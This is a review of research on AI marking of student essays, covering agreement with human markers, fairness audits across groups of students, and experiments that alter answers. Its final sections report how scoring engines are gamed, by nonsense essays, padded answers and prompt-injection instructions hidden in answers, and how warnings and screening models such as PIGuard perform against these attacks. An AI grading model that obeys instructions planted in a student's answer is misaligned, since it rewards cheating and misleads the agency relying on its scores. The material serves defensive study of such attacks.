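Newer and stronger models also had trouble marking the best and worst work. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 volunteers at three British universities, and examiners had marked them between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tried prompts ranging from one sentence to a full rubric with the expected spread of marks. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then used that prompt on all 761.

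British universities group marks into classes (first, 2:1, 2:2, third and fail). The models gave the same class as the human markers for 63% of the 133 Cambridge essays, 53% of the 172 from Nottingham and 35% of the 456 from Manchester Metropolitan, or about 44% of all the essays.

The high figure for Cambridge may be due to its range of marks, which was the narrowest, rather than to better marking. A model that gave nearly every student a middling mark would often predict the right class there, but would make many more errors at Manchester Metropolitan, where the range was widest. Knowing how often two human examiners agree on the class would also help, since one mark can separate a 2:1 from a first.

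Essays with a human mark of 75, a solid first, got several points less from every model on average, while those with a 50 got several points more. The models were most accurate in the high 50s and low 60s. The researchers also found that the models gave too much weight to length, range of vocabulary and complex sentences, though experiments with altered answers are a better test of whether these features raise marks.

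Even a perfect machine's marks would show some of the pull towards the middle. An essay with a human mark of 75 is more likely than most to have had a generous marker. If the average mark is 62 and 80% of the variation in marks reflects real differences between essays, the true marks of essays given 75 average about 72. The researchers could check whether the model adds to the pull by grouping the essays by machine mark instead. If the essays that a model marked highest had even higher human marks on average, the model's marks would be too close to the middle.

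Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, using four sets of prompts and seven marking criteria. The models' overall marks were often close to the human ones, but they differed much more on single criteria and individual essays. The models generally gave higher marks than the human markers, in a narrower range, raising the marks of weak essays and lowering those of strong ones.

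William Kay, a co-author of the study, told Times Higher Education that the models failed "even with extensive training" (*AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026). This training consisted of extra prompts and did not change the models' weights, so the study doesn't show how well a model trained on thousands of marked essays would do. Only one academic had marked each essay, so the models' errors can't be separated from that person's.

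The models were fairly consistent. When Kay and colleagues had models mark 15 essays five times each, the marks for a criterion typically varied by about five points or less. In the Cambridge-led study, the models gave the same essay the same or a similar mark each time, and marks from different models agreed more with each other than with the examiners' marks.

### Feedback and trust

The Cambridge-led researchers also asked the models for written feedback, which was three to eight times as long as the examiners'. When they limited the models' feedback to a similar length, focus groups of staff and students struggled to tell the two apart. Some people thought less of the feedback once they knew a machine had written it. The models can therefore imitate feedback, but we cannot tell from this whether students learn more from it.

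Many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. Staff worried about trust, motivation and their own professional judgement. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, argues that assessment also helps students feel seen, an objection that would remain even if the marks were more accurate. The project's summary, ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, recommends that people keep authority over final marks and that universities test any system on their own students' work. The researchers see a use for AI as a second check, for example to send an essay back to an examiner when the AI's mark is far from the examiner's.

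### Choosing the better of two essays

Comparative judgement may reduce the pull towards the middle, because the judge only chooses the better of two essays and never gives a mark. After many such choices, a statistical model places every essay on a scale, at the positions that best fit all the choices. If essay A has position a and essay B has position b, the chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). This is 50% when the essays are equal, 73% when A is one unit ahead and 95% when it is three units ahead. Turning the positions into marks or grades requires some essays whose marks people have already settled.

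Schools have used comparative judgement with teachers as judges, and a language model can take the teachers' place. No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement for schools, offers AI judging. The figures for how well the AI agrees with teachers come from the company itself.

A percentage of agreement means little unless the reader knows how different the essays in each pair were. Under the formula above, two independent judges would agree on 91% of pairs that are three units apart but only 61% of pairs one unit apart. A provider could get a high figure by including many pairs that are far apart. Language models can also favour an essay because of its position in the prompt, and Kucia and colleagues mention earlier research on this bias. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the bias.

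### Whether agreement measures writing

People who defend agreement as evidence argue that exams already rely on trained readers with a rubric. If those readers' marks are good evidence of writing skill, a machine that reproduces them on new essays must have picked up much of the same information. The French results support this view. The best model came closer to the judgement of a large panel than individual raters did. Its training essays answered 852 different questions, so it could hardly have memorised what a good answer to each one looked like. The models' levels also had nearly the same correlations with vocabulary, sentence structure and errors as the human levels did.

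Critics reply that a machine can give the same mark as a human for the wrong reasons. One French candidate wrote a message about two burglars who had stolen a bag containing identity papers. The spelling was very poor, but a French speaker could work out what had happened. Human raters placed the message at B1, while the model placed it two levels lower, at A1. Another candidate, who had typed "è" in place of almost every "e", perhaps because of a keyboard problem, also dropped to A1. Wilkens and colleagues suspect that the model relies heavily on spelling errors. Such cases are too rare to have much effect on QWK. The model also cannot recognise an off-topic essay, which is one reason the French agency uses its engine alongside human raters.

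Karjus and colleagues raise a problem with the rubric. They had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the Estonian grade 12 exam, using the published criteria, and then had the same model score them. It gave 19 of them full marks, but gave the pupils' essays an average of 18 out of 27. They conclude that the rubric describes qualities that a machine can produce in a text on demand. However, no person scored the generated essays, and the model may be biased towards its own writing.

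Agreement between machine and human scores is strong evidence that a machine can replace one of two raters, if it holds at every level and on new questions. It is much weaker evidence that either the machine or the rater has measured writing. In 2012 David Williamson and colleagues proposed that agencies also compare machine scores with independent measures, such as results from other parts of the test. Wilkens and colleagues had no such results for their candidates. An agency could collect several pieces of writing from the same students over a year, have a panel judge them, and see whether the machine's exam marks predict the panel's judgements as well as the human marks do. If the human marks predicted them clearly better, this would support the critics by showing that the machine missed something about writing that agreement had not revealed.

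## Audits of errors across groups of students

A machine's scores can match human scores well on average but poorly for one group of students, and a learner model's predictions can have the same fault. An audit sorts the system's test results by a student characteristic, such as sex, family income or first language, and compares how well the system did for each group. Audits can use several measures for this comparison, and a system that passes on one may fail on another.

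### Averages, error rates and ABROCA

The simplest audit compares how often a model makes a given prediction for each group. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal, but the groups' actual outcomes may differ. Women drop out of some online data science courses more often than men, and Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, point out that a model forced to predict equal dropout rates could not be used to direct extra support to women.

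For essays, auditors usually compare machine and human scores within each group. The standardised mean difference is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If a group's essays average 3.3 from the machine and 3.5 from people, and the standard deviation is 1, the standardised mean difference is −0.2. This difference can be zero even when the machine overrates a group's weakest writers and underrates its strongest.

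When software acts on a cut-off, auditors can compare its error rates across groups. The equalised odds criterion requires the software to catch the same share of positive cases in each group and to raise false alarms about the same share of negative ones. This tests only one cut-off, though, and schools may use the same model with several.

A ROC curve covers every cut-off at once. It plots the share of positive cases a model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly labels positive, and the area under it is the AUC. Gardner and colleagues proposed drawing a curve for each group and measuring the area between the two, which they called ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area):

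ABROCA = ∫ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here t is the share of negative cases wrongly labelled positive, and ROC(t) is the share of positive cases caught at that point.

Suppose a model ranks half of one group's right answers above all of that group's wrong ones, but cannot separate the other half from the wrong ones. In a second group, it ranks half of the wrong answers below all the right ones, but cannot separate the other half from the right ones. The AUC is 0.75 for both groups, but the model works better for the first group at a strict cut-off and for the second at a lenient one. ABROCA is about 0.17.

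ABROCA does not show which group is worse off. Like AUC, it depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would not change if a model put every poorer pupil's chance of success ten points too low.

A model can have a low ABROCA value and still predict poorly. When Gardner and colleagues compared male and female students on 44 online courses, five models that predicted dropout had average ABROCA values from 0.018 to 0.035. The model with the lowest average had an AUC of only 0.56 and was almost equally poor for both groups.

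### Why the measures conflict

Some of these requirements cannot be met at the same time when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of students who will fail. Suppose software meant to identify students likely to fail flags 80% of those who will fail and 10% of those who will pass, in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 100 | 100 |
| Will fail | 40 | 10 |
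| Correctly flagged | 32 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged | 6 | 9 |
| All flagged | 38 | 17 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 47% |

The software satisfies equalised odds, but it flags 38% of group A and 17% of group B, so it does not satisfy demographic parity. A teacher can also be fairly confident that a flagged pupil in group A will fail, while a flagged pupil in group B is more likely to pass than fail.

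To make 84% of its flags in group B correct while still catching eight failing pupils, the software could wrongly flag only one or two of the 90 who will pass. A pupil in group A who would pass would then be about six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

The same problem arises with other numbers. If a share p of a group will fail, and the software catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are right is pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]. When c and f are the same for every group, this share is higher in groups where more students fail, unless there are no false alarms. Better predictions reduce the conflict but don't remove it unless they are perfect.

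The measure that should take priority depends on what happens to flagged pupils. When a flag brings free tutoring, the worst error is to miss a pupil who needs help, but when it keeps a pupil out of an advanced course, false alarms matter more.

### Free school meals and the Eedi data

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited four deep knowledge-tracing models on two public data sets. One held 15.9 million answers from 118,971 pupils to multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi, a British learning platform. The other held 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 Open University students.

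The Eedi analysis compared pupils eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, two forms of support linked to low income, with pupils who were eligible for neither. The last row of the table shows AKT, the attentive model, without the component that estimates question difficulty.

| Model | AUC, all pupils | ABROCA, free school meals | ABROCA, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
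| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| AKT without question difficulty | 0.766 | 0.018 | 0.003 |

Every model predicted the eligible pupils' answers less accurately than other pupils' answers. AKT was the most accurate model and had the largest gap between the two groups. Removing its question-difficulty component eliminated both its lead in accuracy and its extra gap, which is good evidence that this component caused both. Retraining AKT from three different random starts changed its ABROCA by no more than 0.0003, so random variation in training does not explain its difference from the other models.

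AKT raised the overall AUC by about 4.2 points over DKT (counting 0.01 as a point) and widened the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others by about 0.5. If the other pupils gained about as much as the average, disadvantaged pupils gained roughly 3.7 points. Dang and colleagues conclude that disadvantaged pupils "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy, but that is probably the wrong way to put it, because predictions for these pupils also improved a lot, though slightly less than for others. The researchers suggest returning to an older model as one response to a failed audit, but this would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for both groups.

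### How much a gap of 0.02 matters

On Eedi, the ABROCA values match the differences in AUC. Given one right and one wrong answer, DKT would rank them in the wrong order about 18 more times in 1,000 for eligible pupils than for others, and AKT about 23 more times. A teacher would not notice this difference, and Dang and colleagues do not claim that it harms anyone directly.

The gap looks larger when a cut-off is applied. When any chance above 50% counted as a prediction of success, the models predicted success about 11 percentage points less often for eligible pupils, whose actual success rate was about 7 points lower (53% against 60%). Even among answers with the same outcome, the rate of predicted success differed by up to 9 points between the two groups. Much of this probably follows from the difference in actual success rates, because a model with accurate probabilities for both groups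 would still predict success less often for the group with the lower rate. But under a rule such as "below 50%, offer an easier question", poorer pupils who were ready for a harder question could get an easier one more often than other pupils who were also ready.

The average also hides variation between topics. For AKT, the median ABROCA across 195 topics was 0.029, compared with about 0.018 expected by chance with so few answers per topic. The worst topic reached 0.122. Up to 39 topics had larger gaps than chance would explain, though this count is probably too high because the test treated each pupil's answers as independent. These figures matter more than the overall one to a school that uses the software to decide who moves on from a topic.

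### Attempts to close the gap

Dang and colleagues tried two standard remedies, reweighting and adversarial training. Reweighting gives some training answers more weight than others so that both groups succeed equally often in the weighted data. At the success rates in the Eedi test data, a right answer from an eligible pupil would have a weight of about 1.1 and a wrong one about 0.9. Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict a student's group from the first network's hidden state, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail.

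Neither remedy changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 in any model that kept its accuracy. The only large change was on the Open University data, where adversarial training cut AKT's ABROCA for sex from 0.019 to 0.004 but also cut its AUC from 0.84 to 0.71. With adversarial training at full strength, the second network could guess students' groups no better than chance, yet the gap remained, so the failure was not simply a fault in the program.

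There was little reason to expect either method to work. Reweighting balances the groups' success rates, but ABROCA does not depend on those rates. Hiding a pupil's group from the network does not make that pupil's answers easier to predict. Eligible pupils had an average of 148 test answers each, compared with 180 for the others, and may also have guessed more often. Collecting more data about them might help more than changing the training method.

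A different cut-off for each group could equalise the error rates. Dang and colleagues did not test this, and Gardner and colleagues note that people commonly reject such treatment as discriminatory.

### Slow learners and Bayesian knowledge tracing

Most earlier audits of knowledge tracing examined the older Bayesian method (BKT), although *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined models for language learners. Zambrano and colleagues found that BKT did almost equally well across groups defined by race, gender, income, special needs and English-learner status. Stinar and colleagues compared pupils of different reading ability and found a small gap overall but much larger ones on individual skills. Reweighting hardly helped there either. These results do not prove that BKT is fairer than deep models, because the studies used different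 students and Dang and colleagues did not run BKT on theirs.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, asked what happens to students when the software acts on its estimates. They used simulated students, so they knew who had learned the skill. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning it at each attempt, and fast learners had a 30% chance. They fitted one BKT model to a mixture of both groups, with a resulting learning rate of about 10%, and ended practice when the model's estimated probability of mastery passed 95%. They also tried separate models for the two groups and a simple rule based on correct answers in a row.

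| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who had not learned the skill | Fast learners who had not learned it | Unneeded questions (slow, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BKT model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0, 5.1 |
| A BKT model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6, 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4, 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9, 9.8 |

A gap of five points is small for one skill. Over a course of 20 skills, though, the software would wrongly count about one skill as learned for the average slow learner, while only about one fast learner in 17 would have such an error. The damage could grow if later skills build on earlier ones. The single model was still far fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice, which would have required about 46 unnecessary questions per student to get the gap as low.

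Fitting a separate model to each group helped in the first simulation because its students learned each skill all at once, as Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) assumes. In a second simulation, students improved gradually. When the software marked the skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly, and fast learners had a 60% chance. Separate models did not change this 11-point gap. A teacher who saw only the mastery label would not know about it.

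Equal AUCs do not ensure that groups of students learn equally. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* describes a simulation in which one group guessed more often and learned more slowly than the other. A single model had an AUC of 0.67 for both groups, but it ended practice when the slower group had learned 29% of the skills and the faster group 75%. With a separate model matched to each group, the AUCs were unequal, at 0.74 and 0.67, but both groups learned about 96% of the skills. The slower group needed 308 exercises and the faster group 105. An audit based on AUC or ABROCA alone could therefore have led to choosing the single model, even though students learned far less with it.

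### Essay scores by ethnicity

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report described their 2024 results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human scores averaged 3.7 and the model's 2.8. The model's scores were about 1.1 points lower than the human scores for Asian American students (3.2 against 4.3) and about 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang put the extra gap for Asian American students at about a quarter of a point. If the standard deviation of the scores were one point, that would be an extra standardised difference of about −0.25.

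GPT-4o may have lowered Asian American students' scores more than other students' because it narrowed the range of scores, rather than because of anything specific to their writing. It gave only three essays a 6, while people had given 732, and Asian American students had the highest human scores. Their average was 0.6 points above the overall average on human scores and 0.4 above it on the model's. Shrinking every difference between essays by a third would be enough to produce that change. Comparing essays with the same human score would help to separate this effect from a penalty on the group.

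Other engines have instead overrated some groups of students. A 2012 study found that e-rater, an older ETS engine, overrated English-test essays by people from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some had memorised well-structured paragraphs. On a reading test, an engine based on BERT also gave Asian American students higher marks than human markers did. An audit of one engine is therefore a poor guide to the errors of another.

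### Essay scores by first language

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested Google's Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion weights, after further training on 480 scored essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. ETS had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The offset in the table shows how far, in standard deviations, the model's scores for a group were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

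| First language | Essays in the human high band | Model's offset | High essays the model also put in the high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 86% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 79% |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 80% |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 75% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 74% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 71% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 69% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 57% |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 59% |
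| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 52% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 58% |

On a five-point scale, medium-band essays by speakers of the four European languages scored an average of 0.33 points higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. The model moved nearly half of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays down a band, compared with one in seven of the German speakers'.

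The number of training essays from each group does not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers (56 and 52), yet their offsets had opposite signs.

Gayed offers two explanations. The model may penalise features of writing that come from a person's first language, or the essays may really differ in quality within a band. The second has some support, because the order of the groups by offset is almost the same as their order by share of high essays (rank correlation about 0.96). A group with many high essays probably also has medium essays near the top of the medium band, and a good scorer should give those higher marks. The model could still be biased if it exaggerates a real difference. The public data contain only the bands, so settling the question would require the original scores or new human ratings.

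Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a poor way to compare these groups because it tends to be lower for groups whose essays vary less in quality. QWK was 0.53 for German speakers, whose essays were mostly in the top two bands, and 0.71 for Turkish speakers, although exact agreement was similar, at 77% and 80% respectively.

### When the human scores are biased

Suppose raters mark one group's essays 0.3 points too low because they dislike features of its dialect. An engine that copies the raters perfectly has a standardised mean difference of zero between its scores and theirs, so it passes the audit. An engine that corrects the bias appears to favour the group and might fail.

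*Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) considers bias in the measurement as well as in the algorithm. Comparing an engine's scores with those of human raters can detect only bias that the engine adds. The ETS study of GPT-4o adjusted its gaps for randomness in the human scores, but this does not remove any bias that the engine and the raters share.

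A gap in human scores doesn't prove that raters are biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that lower scores for Black students may partly reflect unequal schooling, which can affect how well students learn to write. Its analysis focused on whether ChatGPT treated the groups differently.

Researchers need other evidence of skill to test the human scores themselves. One method, differential item functioning, checks whether people from different groups who have the same estimated ability on the whole test score differently on one task. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (2022) applied it to an engine that scores spoken English and found no significant difference by gender or race. The paper examined only one task, and the method cannot detect a bias that affects the whole test, because the ability estimates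 would contain it too.

### Small groups and single data sets

Chance alone can make results for small groups look unequal. ABROCA is especially prone to this because it treats every gap between the two groups' ROC curves as positive, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model with an AUC of 0.8 for each of two equally large groups. Although the groups did not really differ, the median ABROCA was 0.08 when the test set had 100 cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Uneven group sizes, or a rare outcome such as dropping out, raised these figures further.

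The Eedi gap of 0.018 could therefore easily arise by chance in a test set of 1,000 answers, but Dang and colleagues had about 250,000 answers from eligible pupils. They also ran a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the students and checks how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. None of their 200 shuffles produced a gap that large. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) recommends this kind of test because ABROCA follows no standard statistical distribution.

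Chance does not bias a standardised mean difference in either direction, but an auditor who checks 11 groups and reports the largest gap will often pick a small group with an unusual sample. For instance, only 15 of the German speakers' TOEFL essays were in the low band. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a method designed to work better with small samples. Small groups can also hide real gaps, so an audit that finds no significant difference does not show that a system is fair unless the audit was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

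Even a large audit supports conclusions only about the model, students and outcome it examined. On Eedi, the models predicted boys' and girls' answers about equally well. On the Open University data, they predicted women's results less well than men's, with an ABROCA of 0.015 to 0.019, but there was no clear gap between students from more and less deprived areas.

Those Open University results depended on which mark counted as success. Dang and colleagues used 70 because about 96% of results were above the official pass mark of 40. When they repeated the audit with a mark of 60, the gap between men and women was no longer significant. With a mark of 40, it was about twice as large, and a gap by area deprivation also appeared, though they did not correct either result for the number of tests they had run.

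The conclusions are also limited because about 71% of the Eedi pupils had no record of whether they were eligible for free school meals. If schools that keep such records differ from those that don't, the gap among pupils without records could be larger or smaller than 0.018. The audit gives Eedi and schools using similar models good reason to check their own pupils' results by income and topic, but they cannot use it to predict what they will find.

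## Experiments that alter the student's answer

The TOEFL audit could not show whether the model penalised traces of a writer's first language or whether the lower-scoring groups wrote weaker essays. An experiment can separate these explanations. Researchers change one property of an answer, keep everything else the same, and have the machine score both versions.

Some changes to an answer should not affect its score. If Ana explains correctly why a ball speeds up as it falls but misspells "gravity", she should still get the same mark on a science question. But if someone adds "not" to her main claim, the explanation becomes wrong and the score should change. An engine that still gives full marks cannot be relying on what the sentence means.

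Agreement studies and audits compare answers by different students, and those answers differ in many ways. The Cambridge-led finding that models overvalue length has this weakness, because students who write longer answers often write better ones. An experiment can instead compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in length, so that any difference in score comes from the length or from random variation in the scoring. Researchers can measure this variation by having the machine score the unchanged answer several times, but it is much harder to make sure that only one thing has changed.

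### Style without a change in content

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested how writing style affects scores. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two language models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

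| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six drops were statistically significant. Llama's deduction for informal language was consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every essay lost about two points. In mathematics and programming, the average change was about 0.1 points. One of the 12 comparisons in those subjects was significant, a 0.4-point drop from Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics, which could be due to chance.

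Every prompt included an instruction to ignore grammar, spelling, style and informal language, but the penalty on essays remained. The instruction may have reduced the penalty, though Jadhav and colleagues never ran the models without it to check.

The results probably differ between subjects because a correct equation is correct in any wording. The essay result is harder to interpret, because the force of an argument depends partly on its wording, so an essay rewritten in slang may argue less well. The researchers wrote and altered the essays themselves, and they report no independent check that the content stayed the same. A better benchmark would be scores from human markers who followed the same instructions and marked both versions without knowing about the experiment. If they also took a point off the informal essays, only the rest of Llama's deduction would count as the model's own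 bias.

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that the TOEFL model penalised first-language features, though it used different models and invented essays. It started only from good answers, so it cannot show whether polished writing would raise the mark for a wrong answer.

### Negation and multilingual writing

Negation is a useful test because adding "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning while leaving nearly all its vocabulary unchanged, so an engine that relies on vocabulary will score both versions alike. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) cites two separate studies from 2020, one by Kassner and Schütze and one by Ettinger, in which the language models of the time were largely insensitive to negation when filling in missing words. In *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025), Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues still described negation as a substantial challenge,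 and they built paired examples in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian to study it. These tests used general sentences rather than students' answers, and models have improved a great deal since 2020. The results are a reason to test a scoring engine on negation, but they don't show that it will fail.

In *AIBAT*, Karumbaiah, Yin and Bharadwaj (2025) built a tool that lets teachers run such tests themselves. It comes with two middle-school science topics, including how an object's potential energy depends on its height. The teacher sees 20 short answers that a language model has judged acceptable or unacceptable. The tool then generates variations of each answer, including misspellings, negations, paraphrases and Spanish translations, and shows how the model judges them. Charts show which kinds of variation the teacher and the model disagree on most.

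Fourteen teachers tried the method while thinking aloud. They liked being able to check the model's decisions, and several said this would make them trust it more. The study's contribution is the method. It examined the teachers' reactions but did not measure how often the model failed on negation or Spanish. Another language model writes the variations, so a teacher also has to check that each one means what it should. For example, negating a wrong answer can make it right.

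Whether a score should change is sometimes a matter of policy. A science teacher may accept a correct answer in Spanish, while a teacher of English composition may not. In *Evaluating Language Models Using Linguistic Variations in Multilingual Learners' Writing*, Barron, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked teachers about variations common in multilingual students' writing, then assessed how the model Llama 3.1 responds to them. The researchers treat moving between languages as a way of conveying meaning. One teacher said that pupils in a single middle-school class could write at anything from a third-grade to a high school level, and wanted different criteria for different grades.

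Researchers can also keep the answer the same and change the information the model is given about the student. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, describes a study of four popular language models, whose feedback changed when the prompt included information about a student's identity, learning needs or motivation. Some of that change may be useful, because good teachers adapt their feedback too, but a change in the score would be much harder to defend.

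### Nonsense essays and padded answers

Students have a reason to look for changes that raise their marks without improving their answers. In the best-known demonstration that this is possible, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with a group of students in 2014 to build the Babel generator. The program turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but incoherent essay full of long words. Several commercial scoring engines gave its essays high marks. ETS, which makes one of those engines, later developed a filter to detect them, but a filter built around one program's output may miss other kinds of nonsense.

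*GradingAttack* (2026) summarises research that found similar weaknesses in neural networks that score short answers. In 2020 Ding and colleagues tried random characters, shuffled words and machine-written text, and even the simple tricks made the scoring much less accurate. Filighera and colleagues warned the same year that students might exploit such faults. In 2024 they added adjectives and adverbs to wrong answers, and scorers based on BERT and T5, another pre-trained network, then accepted them. People who read the altered answers seldom suspected cheating, so a teacher who only glances at an answer may not catch such padding.

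One response, called adversarial training, is to train the engine on gamed answers labelled with the correct scores. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) applies it in medical education, using strategies that test-takers commonly try when unsure of an answer. This should help most against tricks that resemble the training examples.

### Instructions hidden in an answer

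When a large language model scores an answer, it receives the agency's instructions and the student's answer as one stretch of text, so it may follow an instruction that the student has written into the answer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Older engines that only count features don't have this weakness because they don't work from written instructions.

Karjus and colleagues added one sentence to each of 100 of their grade 9 essays and scored them with GPT-4.1, using a prompt with no protection. The addition raised the total by 6.4 points out of 27 on average. Every essay gained at least two points, and one gained 16. GPT-4.1 had given the grade 9 essays an average of about 18, so a typical essay gained roughly 70% of the points still available.

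*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 30 questions from four subject areas and 100 real student answers to each. The researchers added the same hidden text to answers on different questions, as a student who had not seen the exam in advance might do. Across five language models, the score rose in 57% of attempts.

The results behind that average varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the score it gave in fewer than 10% of attempts when the hidden text contained a direct instruction, but it was more vulnerable to misleading material without one. The two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, were generally easier to manipulate than the commercial ones.

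The 57% figure also counts even small rises, and some scores would rise by chance if the model marked the same answer twice. In one set of tests on GPT-5-mini, scores rose in 29% of attempts, but the average gain was 3% of the scale and was not statistically significant. However, an answer that already has full marks cannot gain, so the 57% figure may understate how many answers a model would overrate. Adding harmless text of the same length to the answers would have shown how much of the effect came from the instructions.

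### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the scoring prompt, telling the model to treat everything in the student's answer as material to mark and never as an instruction. Li and colleagues found that warnings changed the scores of ordinary answers by less than 1%. They also tested screening, in which a separate model, such as PIGuard or OSS-Guard, checks each answer for hidden instructions before scoring. The table shows their results averaged over the five scoring models.

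| Hidden text | Scores raised despite a warning | Scores raised despite PIGuard | Caught by PIGuard | Caught by OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by people | 46% | 8% | 94% | 96% |
| Instructions written by a language model | 22% | 8% | 88% | 7% |
| Misleading material without a direct command | 65% | 18% | 78% | 3% |

Overall, the share of attempts that raised a score fell from 57% to about 44% with warnings and to about 11% with PIGuard. OSS-Guard worked slightly better than PIGuard against the familiar kind of attack but had almost no effect on the other two kinds. An agency that tested it only on familiar attacks would have badly overestimated its protection. The attacks were fairly simple and were not designed to get past PIGuard.

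The position of a warning may matter. Li and colleagues measured how much weight Qwen3-4B gave to each sentence. A warning placed before the student's answer cut the weight on the hidden instruction by about 55%, while warnings after the answer cut it by about 30%. These measurements come from inside one small model, and a lower weight does not guarantee a correct score.

The PIGuard results rest on the assumption that every answer it catches gets the score it would have had without the hidden text. In practice, someone has to decide what to do with a flagged answer, and most flagged students may be innocent. The published figures imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.4% of ordinary answers. If 100 answers out of 100,000 contained hidden instructions, it would catch between 78 and 94 of them and also flag about 400 honest ones. Giving every flagged answer a zero would punish at least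 four honest students for each cheat caught.

Sending flagged answers to a person avoids this. Karjus and colleagues expect that human review would catch most hidden instructions, though they did not test this. Their expectation is plausible when someone reads the whole answer, since a command to the marker looks out of place in an essay. But a reviewer who sees only flagged answers cannot catch the ones the screening missed. People can also disagree about odd answers. In the Estonian data, one marker gave a simple but mostly grammatical essay 19 points out of 27 and another gave it zero, although this may be a recording error.

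### Whether students would do this

The usual objection is that few real students write nonsense or hide instructions in their work. Most want to answer the question, and a student caught cheating in an exam could lose far more than a few marks. This is a reasonable argument against using attack success rates to estimate how many scores are wrong. It does not apply to the style experiment, because many students write informally or in a second language without trying to cheat.

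In Estonia's trial exam, some pupils wrote a few words, a poem or something irrelevant, mostly because they did not take the exam seriously. This is weak evidence about deliberate gaming in an exam that counts, where students have more to gain and more to lose. Cheating could spread quickly once a trick became known, since the hidden text in the Li experiment worked without any knowledge of the question.

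An exam agency could estimate how often students hide instructions to its scoring software in their answers by having people read a random sample of real answers, including those the software had not flagged. The sample would need to be large. If readers found no hidden instructions in 3,000 answers, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, but that could still mean up to 100 cases among 100,000 answers. The agency could also compare practice tests with graduation exams to see whether students try this more often when the stakes are higher, and it should repeat the check after any trick becomes widely known.

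## Records from public examinations graded by machine

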